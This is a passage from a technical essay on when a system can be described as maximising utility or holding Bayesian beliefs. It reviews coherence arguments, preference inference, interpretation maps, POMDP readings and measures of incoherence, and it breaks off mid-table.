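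This second definition matches what Yudkowsky meant, but Ngo finds problems with it. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, so the traveller may have changed their mind on the way, though Ngo accepts that a very capable agent would probably avoid such changes. The definition also excludes some natural goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world would be enough to determine whether they succeeded, since the records could be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song also won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they played the rest.

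The third problem is that states never recur exactly. The traveller comes home slightly older and with new memories, so they paid to reach a state they had never been in before, and the contradiction disappears. Similarly, if you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, you now remember refusing. Most people would ignore that memory and call your choices inconsistent, but an agent can care enormously about it without violating any theorem.

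Ngo concluded that people should talk about "goal-directedness", an openly subjective concept, instead of formal coherence. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in the two definitions but still stood by the general argument.

The third problem is less damaging for science than it sounds, because an economist can decide in advance that every arrival in San Francisco counts as the same outcome. The claim that the traveller maximises a utility function over cities is then definite and false. Tests of consistency on purchase data depend on similar decisions. Ngo shows that the economist has to make this decision because the theorem does not supply it.

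### Starting from exploitation, and opening the black box

In his reply to Ngo below *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, Wentworth agrees that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a bad place to start, because it assumes lotteries without explaining what a probability physically corresponds to. He would rather assume that nobody can exploit the agent and derive the probabilities from that. He cites Dutch book arguments and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Roughly, the theorem is that if no combination of trades gives a riskless profit, then there are probabilities under which every asset's price equals its expected payoff (ignoring interest).

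For example, if a ticket that pays $1 when it rains costs 60 cents, the price behaves like a probability of 0.6. Wentworth notes that the probabilities need not be unique. If the possibilities are rain, snow and dry weather, and the market trades only the rain ticket, any split of the remaining 0.4 between snow and dry weather fits the price.

This improves on assuming lotteries, but it doesn't exclude the twitching robot. Nobody can exploit the robot either, because it makes no trades and values nothing it could lose.

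The second part of the reply does better. Ngo's difficulties arise because an observer sees only what the agent did, not what it would have done in other circumstances. If we knew the agent's complete mechanism, we could work that out. The claim that the agent prefers to travel in circles would then be a hypothesis about which computation it performs with its internal notion of travelling in circles. Alexander's robot would no longer count as a maximiser in any interesting sense, because we would find only a threshold on the camera image. Nor would a robot whose motors are driven by a random number generator, since we would find no ranking of histories in it.

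But someone first has to find the "internal notion of travelling in circles" among the wires or molecules, which is easy in a program with labelled variables and very hard in a cell. Wentworth's reply shows that evidence about mechanism could settle the matter, but it gives no method for inferring a preference from a physical state.

### Incentives towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a different objection to Shah. She thinks the important question is what coherence makes more likely, whereas his argument is about what it logically implies. A utility function that fits a creature's behaviour also needn't match the preferences that produce it. If those preferences conflict, the creature may have a reason to change, even if an observer can easily find a utility function that fits what it does.

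In her example, Assistant-Bot negotiates a gym membership for its owner. It offers $5 a week for an ordinary membership, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evening access. Perhaps the bot likes agreeing to things, or likes prices with a larger sum of prime factors. But if it only wants a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

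Grace describes three ways this could produce change. The agent might revise its own preferences, its designers (or a selection process) might revise them, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it. She also expects the changes to be small. A creature that will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to come to love one exact sequence of trades. Selection could act similarly on organisms, since one that burns energy going round in circles will tend to lose out to one that doesn't.

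Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the force is, and that humans still break the independence axiom in well-known experiments after hundreds of thousands of years. Some odd preferences, such as valuing red balls more on Tuesdays, face no internal pressure at all. The force may also not act on a system without anything like preferences. In discussion, Shah and Grace agreed on much of this, because he had argued against the step from "intelligent" to "has some goals", while she was defending the step from weak or conflicting goals to strong ones.

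Ngo objected that nobody has explained what a real system's internal preferences are. When Grace tries to define them, she describes a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo compared utility to "health points" in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a person contains a number of health points.

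A commenter replied that such a theorem could still be very valuable, and compared it to a proof that the best way to prioritise patients in an emergency is to give each a number of health points and deduct similar amounts for similar injuries. The commenter thought this proof would be a big step forward even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would be a terrible guide to designing an artificial liver.

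I think they are both right, about different uses of the concept. An economist predicting purchases is like the emergency doctor, and can use utilities without finding them in anyone's head. Wentworth's project of recovering a cell's utility function from its physics is much more like building the liver.

### An independent measuring scale

Another proposal is to require a scale, such as money or food, on which more is better whatever else the system wants. Wentworth has called this a "measuring stick of utility". Suppose someone pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange, and then $1 to swap the orange back for an apple. They end up with the same fruit and $2 less. Either they are irrational, they have no utility function over fruit, or they don't value having more money when the fruit is the same. If we already know that they value money, we can rule out the last explanation, and their behaviour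 counts against the claim that they maximise a utility over fruit and money.

The rock can't meet even this weak requirement, because there is nothing it is better off having more of. A bacterium might meet it if biologists use its energy supply as the scale, because swimming in circles would then be a measurable loss of energy.

However, the scale needs independent evidence. An animal that has eaten enough may not want more food, and a tourist who pays for a round trip is not wasting money. If a theorist can drop the scale whenever the results look bad, they can again describe any behaviour as maximising some utility, as in Shah's construction.

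### Whether incoherent agents must lose something

Grace's argument and the measuring-scale proposal both rely on a connection between incoherence and waste. Many writers on AI safety have claimed a much stronger connection. They say theorems show that any agent risks choosing dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

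Thornley checked the theorems people cite and found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems derive utilities from axioms and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

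Completeness is the weakest assumption. Thornley gives the example of someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. For many people it wouldn't, so they have what he calls a preferential gap. A group can also have such gaps when its members disagree, which is one reason a market may have no single utility function.

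The usual argument against gaps is a money pump. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. An agent with a gap between the album and either version of the egg might swap A for B, and then B for A−, losing a dollar for nothing. But Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses A− and keeps the album. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. The agent loses nothing, even though its preferences between the options don't fit any utility function.

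The best reply came from Shah, who proved a small theorem in the comments. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for every switch between possible worlds and never loses money overall on a round trip. If it would pay $3 to move from world 1 to world 2 and $4 to move from world 2 to world 3, it must demand at least $7 to move back to world 1. So avoiding exploitation does constrain preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem, but noted that it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't establish a utility function over lotteries. Shah acknowledged that having a price for every switch already assumes completeness. By the end, they mostly disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a real error or had just left out an assumption, as people often do when they state a theorem in English.

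A follow-up, *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and tries to prove it false in general. Pressure to avoid waste may therefore make a system more consistent without making it an expected utility maximiser.

Shah can construct a utility function for any behaviour, including that of Thornley's agent, because his function applies to whole histories. It can therefore assign higher utility to refusing A− after giving up A. The agent still has no utility function over the eggs and the album themselves, which is the kind that would help you understand what it wants.

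### Goals and errors

The systems discussed so far perfectly maximise strange utilities. Real systems make mistakes, and claims of *approximate* maximisation allow for them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this allowance makes the problem worse.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits an agent into a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observed behaviour is a policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because p can be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

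The bacterium gives a small case. Imagine a cell that swims on when sugar is ahead and turns when sugar is behind, and let these be the only two situations and actions. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| What the cell wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To move towards sugar | It takes the best action for its goal |
| To move away from sugar | It takes the worst action for its goal |
| Anything at all, such as warmth | It behaves this way whatever it wants |

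Watching the cell for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in both situations. The difference matters if we want to help the cell achieve its goal, since the first explanation implies that we should add sugar and the second that we should remove it. If we knew that the cell always took the best action for its goal, we could reject the second explanation. But if it can make mistakes, we can't tell from its behaviour alone which actions are mistakes.

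Most people would say that the first explanation is obviously the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They name three simple pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 otherwise
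- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1

The second pair is essentially Shah's construction. Applied to a person, it would imply that every slip and bias was exactly what the person wanted. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than π. These three pairs add only a few lines of code to π, so they are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation also adds very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

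Armstrong and Mindermann's argument relies partly on a conjecture that the explanation of a human we would find reasonable is significantly more complex than the simplest possible one. They support it by pointing out that human biases are messy. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include all such details. The conjecture is plausible for people but doubtful for the two-situation cell, where the sensible explanation is about as short as the others. The reversed explanation is a problem for both people and the cell.

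Looking inside the cell would help resolve some of this ambiguity. If a biologist altered the internal signal for sugar and the behaviour changed to match, that would count against a planner that ignores the cell's goals. The reversed explanation is harder to rule out. If the biologist found a quantity that rises with sugar and a process that picks whichever action raises it, one could still call the quantity "dislike" and the process "perverse". We reject that description because we assume that working systems mostly promote their goals.

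Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that we can't infer them from observation alone. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Biologists make a normative assumption when they treat fitness as a bacterium's utility. Treating fitness as a person's utility doesn't work, because people don't aim to maximise fitness.

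### Restrictions that give the claim content

A claim that a system approximately maximises utility can be wrong, and therefore worth testing, if it includes enough of the following restrictions:

- **Fixed outcomes.** The theorist decides before looking at the behaviour what the outcomes are and which differences between them to ignore, for example by counting every arrival in San Francisco as the same.
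- **One utility function across situations.** The function has to fit some of the behaviour and then predict the rest. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* considers a demanding version, with a single fixed utility function over states of the world, and argues that humans and other animals don't fit it.
- **A short description.** A utility function that is as long as the record of behaviour explains nothing. Simplicity isn't sufficient, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, but it does exclude an arbitrary list of twitches.
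- **A scale for losses.** There is some resource, such as energy or money, that the system values according to separate evidence, so that wasting it counts against the claim.
- **A limit on errors.** One common assumption is that an option's probability of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its value, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. This excludes the sugar-hating cell, but it misreads anyone who makes the same mistake repeatedly as wanting the result.
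- **A role in the mechanism.** For a mechanism claim, some physical quantity inside the system has to do the work of the utility, and changing that quantity has to change the system's choices in the way the claim predicts.

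## When a physical state can be read as a belief or a goal

To recover a bacterium's world-model from its physics, a biologist would need a rule that translates molecules into probabilities. We had such a rule for the tally in the sugar example, but only because we invented the cell and the rule together. For a real system, someone has to propose a rule and check it against how the system changes over time. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) specify this check in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. Like Dennett, they treat having beliefs as a matter of interpretation, but whether an interpretation passes their test depends on the system's physics.

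### The consistency condition

A machine, in their sense, has a set Y of internal states, a set S of possible inputs, and an update rule γ. The rule gives the probability γ(y′ | y, s) that the machine moves from state y to state y′ when it receives input s.

The theorist then adds a model, which consists of a set of hypotheses about the outside world and the probability φ(s | h) of receiving input s if hypothesis h is true. The theorist also adds an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state y a probability distribution over the hypotheses. ψ(h | y) is the degree of belief in h that the theorist attributes to the machine when it is in state y.

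The reading is consistent if the belief assigned to the next state is always the Bayesian posterior of the belief assigned to the current one. For finite sets, this means that for all y, y′, s and h,

$$\gamma(y' \mid y, s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h) = \psi_S(s \mid y)\,\psi(h \mid y')$$

Here ψ_S(s | y) is the probability that the reading assigns to input s before it arrives, which is the sum of ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) over all hypotheses h. Dividing both sides by ψ_S(s | y) gives Bayes' rule, with ψ(h | y) as the prior and ψ(h | y′) as the posterior.

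If ψ_S(s | y) is zero, both sides are zero, so the condition holds whatever the machine does next. One of the paper's examples is a machine with three states, which we can read as "undecided", "certain of hypothesis 1" and "certain of hypothesis 2". Two inputs supposedly reveal which hypothesis is true. Input 1 moves the machine from "undecided" to "certain of hypothesis 1". If input 2 then arrives, the machine can jump to any state at random and the reading stays consistent, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after an event of probability zero.

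A more general version of the condition allows the hidden state to change between inputs. The model then gives the joint probability of the next hidden state and the next input, and the machine's next state has to encode the posterior over the new hidden state. This version would suit a swimming bacterium, whose heading changes occasionally.

### One counter with two consistent readings

Suppose a machine watches coin flips and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails, as in the sugar example. We can read the machine as comparing two hypotheses with equal priors, that the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time and that it does so 1/3 of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2^d to 1.

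We can also read the same machine as comparing a 3/4 coin with a 1/4 coin, which is the reading that Virgo and colleagues use. Each flip then changes the odds by a factor of 3, and the odds are 3^d to 1. (The formulas printed in the paper give half the right probabilities and swap the two coins, which appears to be a misprint.)

| d | Probability of the 2/3 coin | Probability of the 3/4 coin |
|---|---|---|
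| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 27/28 |

Both columns pass the test. In the first, for example, a head at d = 1 should raise the probability from 2/3 to (2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 4/5, which is the value the map assigns to d = 2.

Other readings fail, such as reading the counter as comparing a coin that lands heads 80% of the time with a fair one. Under this reading, a head should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a tail should multiply them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A Bayesian who starts with odds of 1 to 1 would therefore have odds of 0.64 to 1 after one head and one tail, but the counter is back at zero, the state it started in. No interpretation map can fix this, because the counter doesn't keep the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

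So the condition excludes some claims about what a machine believes, but it doesn't single out one. Looking inside a system may therefore not settle what it believes. A biologist who found the tally inside the sugar-seeking cell would know that the cell stores the relevant evidence. But the interpretations with a 60% sensor and a 90% sensor would both still be consistent, and they differ greatly in how confident the cell is at any given count.

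A machine that stores more information can be read in more ways. Virgo and colleagues describe one that keeps separate counts of heads and tails. We can read it as estimating a coin's unknown bias, anywhere between 0 and 1. Since the two counts determine their difference, this machine also has every reading that the difference counter has. In the extreme case, a recorder that stores its whole input history has a consistent reading for any prior and any model of that input, because the theorist can assign to each recording the posterior it would justify. A tape recorder therefore passes the test easily, even though all the inference happens in the theorist's assignment of posteriors to recordings.

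### Consistent beliefs can be wrong

The test depends only on the machine's internal dynamics, not on its real environment. Suppose the difference counter is connected to a device that produces heads and tails in strict alternation. Its count goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Under the first reading, the probability it assigns to the head-biased coin alternates between 2/3 and 1/2. Every step is a correct Bayesian update, but the flips are independent in its model, so the machine could never detect the pattern.

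Virgo and colleagues intentionally allow for a reasoner that is consistent but mistaken, since a system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences fail. *Information mechanics* (2026) makes the same distinction. Bayesian updating guarantees internal coherence under an assumed model, but faithful inference about the environment requires further conditions. One is that information about hidden causes must reach the system, because internal processing can rearrange that information but cannot create it.

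Someone who claims that a bacterium "does Bayesian inference about sugar" is therefore claiming at least that its states have a consistent reading and that the model in this reading roughly matches the pool.

### Why thermal noise rules out exact readings

Suppose that any input can take a machine from any state to any other, even if most of these jumps are extremely unlikely. If the machine starts in some state and receives an input that is possible under the reading, it might land in any state, and the condition requires that state to carry the posterior. The starting state and input determine a single posterior, so every state has to carry the same belief.

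Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial because the machine's supposed belief never changes. A finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some transitions have probability exactly zero. They prove this only for the discrete case but expect something similar to hold for more general machines.

The size of the probabilities makes no difference, so a counter that jumps to a random state once in a billion years fails the test as completely as one that jumps every second. Much milder noise can also make a counter fail. Suppose the difference counter's only mistake is to sometimes miss a flip and stay where it is. After a head at d = 0, it may be at 1 or still at 0, so both states must represent the posterior. But d = 0 also represents the prior, so the head cannot have changed the belief. The same argument applies at every other count. If each coin can land either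 way, the only remaining readings are those in which the machine learns nothing.

Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a cell. If this makes every transition possible, the cell has no exact, non-trivial reading of this kind. An ordinary computer running a textbook Bayesian program doesn't have one either, if we count the tiny chance that a stray particle flips any of its bits. An interpretation map can assign one belief to many physical states, so that jumps among those states do no harm. This redundancy makes harmful jumps rarer, but the condition requires them to be impossible.

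This shows that the exact condition is too strict for physical systems to meet, so any claim that they are approximately Bayesian needs a definition of "approximately". I don't think it shows that cells and computers aren't Bayesian. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, but they don't supply one. Such a condition would have to measure how far a system departs from Bayes' rule, so that a rare slip counts as a small error.

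### Naive Bayes models inside a function

Wentworth studies a function f that a system computes from its data x, rather than following a machine's state through time. He asks whether f has a Naive Bayes model embedded in it. In this kind of Bayesian model, one hidden fact affects several measurements, and the errors in those measurements are independent.

His example is a seismologist with a set of unreliable earthquake sensors. The seismologist knows no statistics, but gives each sensor one score for when it goes off and another for when it is silent, and adds up the scores. Suppose sensor A goes off in 90% of earthquakes and 10% of quiet periods, while sensor B goes off in 75% of earthquakes and 25% of quiet periods. A signal from A multiplies the odds of an earthquake by 9, and silence from A divides them by 9. For B the factor is 3. If the seismologist happens to choose scores of +2 and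 −2 for A and +1 and −1 for B, each point corresponds to multiplying the odds by 3. When A goes off and B is silent, the total is +1, which correctly represents a tripling of the odds.

To get the general equation, let θ be the hypothesis that there is an earthquake. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

$$\ln \frac{P(\theta \mid x)}{P(\neg\theta \mid x)} = \ln \frac{P(\theta)}{P(\neg\theta)} + \sum_i \ln \frac{P(x_i \mid \theta)}{P(x_i \mid \neg\theta)}$$

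The first term on the right is a constant, c. Each of the other terms depends on a single sensor, so we can call it g_i(x_i). The system's output might express the posterior in some unusual code, so we also need a function G that translates the output into log odds. The system embeds a Naive Bayes model if

$$G(f(x)) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

for every possible x. We know f, and the unknowns are G, c and the g_i. Solving for them recovers the prior and the supposed reliability of each sensor. The seismologist's total is already a sum of scores, so it satisfies the equation with G(f) = f and c = 0. This holds even if the scores are terrible guesses, in which case the embedded model is wrong.

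Some functions don't satisfy the equation. Take f = x₁x₂ + x₃, and assume that G and the g_i are smooth and strictly monotone (always rising or always falling). If the equation held, we could differentiate it with respect to x₁ and x₃ and divide one result by the other:

$$\frac{\partial f / \partial x_1}{\partial f / \partial x_3} = \frac{g_1'(x_1)}{g_3'(x_3)}$$

For this f, the left-hand side is x₂/1 = x₂, but the right-hand side doesn't involve x₂, so the equation has no solution. In Naive Bayes each measurement has a fixed weight as evidence, whereas here the weight of x₁ depends on x₂. The system could still be Bayesian in some other way, for example if x₂ indicated how reliable the first sensor was.

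In a simplified picture of the neuron in Ngo's example, the weighted sum of incoming signals satisfies the equation, as the seismologist's total does, but the yes-or-no output may not. If the neuron has two on-or-off inputs and fires only when both are on, its output is the same whether neither input is on or only one is. The equation can then hold only if each g_i is constant, which would mean that neither input counts as evidence. Wentworth's definition therefore gives a definite answer for each part of the neuron, but the answer can differ between parts, and anything that just adds up signals meets the definition.

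A reader objected that if G and the g_i are all constants, they solve the equation for any f. Wentworth agreed that he had left out some assumptions. The simplest fix is to require the functions to be monotone, but he regarded this as a mathematical convenience and said he wasn't yet sure which assumptions were right.

He also claims, without proof, that the notion is stable under approximation. A proof would depend on the missing assumptions. Without something like monotonicity, a tiny change to the seismologist's scores could give every combination of sensor readings its own total. G could then map each total to any posterior we liked, and the system would embed every possible Naive Bayes model of those sensors, much as the tape recorder does.

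Another commenter said that the word "embedded" was confusing, since the test works for a Cartesian agent with fixed inputs. Wentworth replied that the test also works without a boundary drawn in advance. One could pick any chunk of a large computation and check whether it embeds such a model, which might help to find the agent-like parts of a system.

### Adding goals and actions

Neither test deals with goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extended the consistency condition to machines that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only noisy observations of a hidden state. Each action affects the next hidden state and earns a reward that depends on the current one. Solving the problem means choosing actions that maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for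 less.

The machine now has an output for each internal state m, written ω(m). Biehl and Virgo count it as solving a POMDP if it meets two requirements. Its states need a consistent interpretation map ψ, where the updating takes account of the effects of its own actions. Its output also has to be the best action for the belief it supposedly holds:

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Here π* is the optimal policy, which gives the best action for each belief.

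They use a problem from Edward Sondik's 1978 work to show that such machines exist. The problem has two hidden states, two actions and two possible observations. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. From m = 0.5, observation 1 moves m to 0.648, and observation 2 moves it to 0.12. If observation 2 then occurs again, m falls to about 0.105 and the machine switches to action 1.

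The switch makes sense given the payoffs. In hidden state 1, action 1 loses 4 and action 2 loses nothing. In hidden state 2, action 1 earns 4 and action 2 earns 3. (The paper lists these figures with the opposite sign and calls them rewards, but the machine's choices make sense only if the paper's figures are losses.) Action 1 is therefore worth taking only when hidden state 1 is unlikely. If only immediate payoffs mattered, the switch would come when the probability of hidden state 1 is 0.2, but the actions also affect what happens later.

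The machine never observes these payoffs. Both the payoffs and the hidden states are part of the interpretation, and neither has to exist physically. Biehl and Virgo allow a reading in which a machine with no outputs takes "actions" that influence its imagined world. They acknowledge the definition's limits. It requires exact Bayesian updating, so the problem with noise applies to it too, and they chose its assumptions for precision rather than to fit living organisms.

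Like the belief, the goal is not unique. If every payoff is zero, all actions are equally good, so any rule for choosing between them is optimal. A theorist who wants to learn about a machine's goals has to exclude readings like this one, just as Wentworth had to exclude the constant functions.

### Readings based on outward behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ignore a system's internal states and ask what an observer could attribute to it from its behaviour. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, including the probability of each response if it behaves randomly.

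The observer attributes to the system a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other behaviour would have a higher probability of success in this environment, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success. The observer attributes the beliefs and the goal together, and neither has to match anything in the system's real surroundings.

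After each step, the system's behaviour is still optimal for an updated version of the imagined environment. These attributions update by Bayes' rule, except that each update also assumes that success hasn't happened yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system has already succeeded and is in situation X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has not succeeded and is in situation Y, where it needs action B to succeed. If the system can't tell which situation it is in, it should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing. It should therefore act as if it were certain of Y, even though an outside observer would put X at 90%. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". They also show that there is always another permissible attribution, in which success happens at most once, that updates by Bayes' rule in the ordinary way.

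Their most important result for this question is that every deterministic behaviour is the unique best behaviour for some teleo-environment. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves this by constructing an environment that tests whether a system follows a given behaviour. At every step, the environment produces a random input and gives a 3/4 chance of success, as long as the system has followed that behaviour exactly. After a single deviation, success is no longer possible. A system that never deviates is therefore certain to succeed eventually. One that first deviated at its tenth step would have a (1/4)¹⁰ chance of never succeeding, or about one in a million. Because that chance is above zero, the original behaviour is strictly better.

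This resembles Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, with beliefs added. The robot twitches left, right, right because it "believes" that any other sequence would ruin its only chance of success. Random behaviour can also be optimal, for instance when nothing the system does matters, but it is never uniquely optimal when compared with every possible behaviour. So a system has a uniquely fitting goal exactly when it is deterministic, which means that a rock has one but many animals do not.

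This observer already knows what the system would do in other circumstances, which Wentworth hoped to work out from its mechanism. That knowledge still doesn't separate agents from non-agents. So if Wentworth is right that looking inside the system helps, it must help by revealing the internal computation itself.

The second paper explicitly questions whether behaviour could ever reveal such a dividing line. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed algorithms for distinguishing agents from devices, but these start from well-defined classes of each. Researchers can still define such classes and test which gives better predictions, but the new result means that the definitions have to contain more than optimality for some goal.

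McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't identify which attributions are better or more natural, whereas Dennett's point was that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the way to identify better attributions involves bounded rationality, where a system competes only with others that have similar limits.

Their example of such a limit is a driver with no memory on a motorway with identical exits. The driver has to leave at the second exit but can't remember whether they have already passed one. If they continue with probability p at each exit, they succeed with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The only optimal strategy for a driver without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit. This strategy doesn't fit a consistently updated belief, because such a belief would make the driver certain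 to take the next exit after passing the first, and they still toss a coin. A small cell has very little memory, so its best strategy might not fit any consistently updated belief either.

### Choosing among the readings

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) concludes that the choice of interpretation map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself". The maps can still be useful in research. For example, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects them to the models that control theorists look for inside regulators.

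*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a description in terms of beliefs captures something about the system only if the system's own dynamics, rather than the modeller's convenience, determine that description. The paper applies this standard to active inference, the theory that organisms infer the hidden causes of their sensations, and treats whether any implementation meets it as an open empirical question.

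The difference counter seems to fail this standard, because its dynamics fit the 2/3 reading and the 3/4 reading equally well. But both readings imply that a rising count favours the coin that lands heads more often, and that only the count matters about the past flips. They differ only in how strong the evidence from each flip is. One could treat what all the non-trivial readings of a system share as a fact about the system, and the rest as the observer's choice. This would be less than Wentworth wants, since a world-model without probabilities doesn't specify how confident the cell is. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also calls for more than this, namely definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure those of an AI system.

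Evidence from outside the machine could narrow the choice further. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a designer intended one reading, or that evolution selected for it. If a bacterium's ancestors lived in pools where the sensor was right 60% of the time, and selection tuned the cell's responses to that figure, a biologist would have good reason to prefer the 60% reading to the 90% one. The cell's beliefs would then depend partly on its history, so two cells with identical molecules could hold different beliefs if their ancestors had lived in different pools.

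## Measuring how far a system departs from the ideal

The exact condition for interpretation maps is too strict for noisy physical systems. Claiming that a real cell is nearly Bayesian, or more Bayesian than another cell, requires a numerical measure instead of this pass-or-fail test. Several measures exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same system.

### Distance from the exact posterior

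Suppose again that a heads-minus-tails count of d means odds of 2^d to 1 that the coin's chance of heads is 2/3 rather than 1/3, but that the counter can't go above 3 or below −3. If the coin lands heads four times and then tails, an unlimited counter goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and finishes with odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. The limited counter goes 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and finishes with odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

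The error is 0.09 if we subtract the probabilities and a factor of 2 if we compare the odds. Statisticians often prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_h P(h) \log_2 \frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) measures how far the system's belief Q is from the exact posterior P. For the clipped counter it is (8/9) log₂(10/9) + (1/9) log₂(5/9), or about 0.04 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.05 bits, so a claim that uses this measure has to specify the direction.

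We can learn little about the counter in general from one sequence of flips. If nobody flips the coin more than three times, the clipped counter is exact. But if we flip the heads coin indefinitely, the exact posterior approaches certainty while the clipped counter keeps moving up and down. It is at 3 about half the time and at zero or below about 12% of the time, and its average divergence settles at about 0.41 bits, ten times the error after those five flips.

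The error also depends on the model used to compute the exact posterior. If the coin never changes, forgetting a flip is always a mistake. The lecture chapter *Bounded Rationality* points out that an ideal Bayesian would still know what they had for dinner on every day of their life. But if someone occasionally swaps the coin for the other one between flips, old flips should count for less. If the chance of a swap is about 3.4% each time, the exact posterior after the same five flips is 0.80, and the clipped counter has no error. If the chance is 11%, the exact posterior is 0.64, and the counter is overconfident instead of underconfident.

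No swap rate makes the counter give the right odds after every sequence, though. After a head and then a tail, the counter is back at zero, which means even odds, but a Bayesian who expects swaps would lean slightly towards the tails coin because the tail is more recent. This Bayesian discounts old flips steadily, while the counter loses information only at its limits. So a biologist who found a cap like this in a cell could reasonably call it an approximation to Bayesian updating in a changing environment, but would still have to show that the cell's environment changes at about the right rate.

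### Guaranteed losses

To measure distance from the exact posterior, we have to know what that posterior is. For a brain, nobody has specified the prior and the model, and the calculation might be intractable anyway. Measures of incoherence avoid this problem because they compare a system's beliefs only with each other.

Suppose someone has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. A Dutch book that sells them a $1 ticket on each costs them $1.20 and pays back $1, so they are certain to lose 20 cents. With $1,000 tickets, they would lose $200 with the same beliefs. Because the size of the loss depends on the stakes, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models give, treats them as a yes-or-no test.

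*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) solves the problem by dividing the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The opponent picks the stakes that maximise this ratio, and the maximum is the rate of incoherence. In the example, the opponent does best with equal stakes on A and not-A. If one stake is at least 1.5 times the other, there is no guaranteed loss.

There are several ways to measure the size of a bet. One could use the face value of the ticket, the most that the incoherent person could lose on it, or the most that the opponent could lose on it. One also has to combine the sizes of several bets, either by adding them or by taking the largest. Applied to the example, these choices give six different rates:

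| Size of each bet | Adding the sizes | Taking the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of the ticket | 0.10 | 0.20 |
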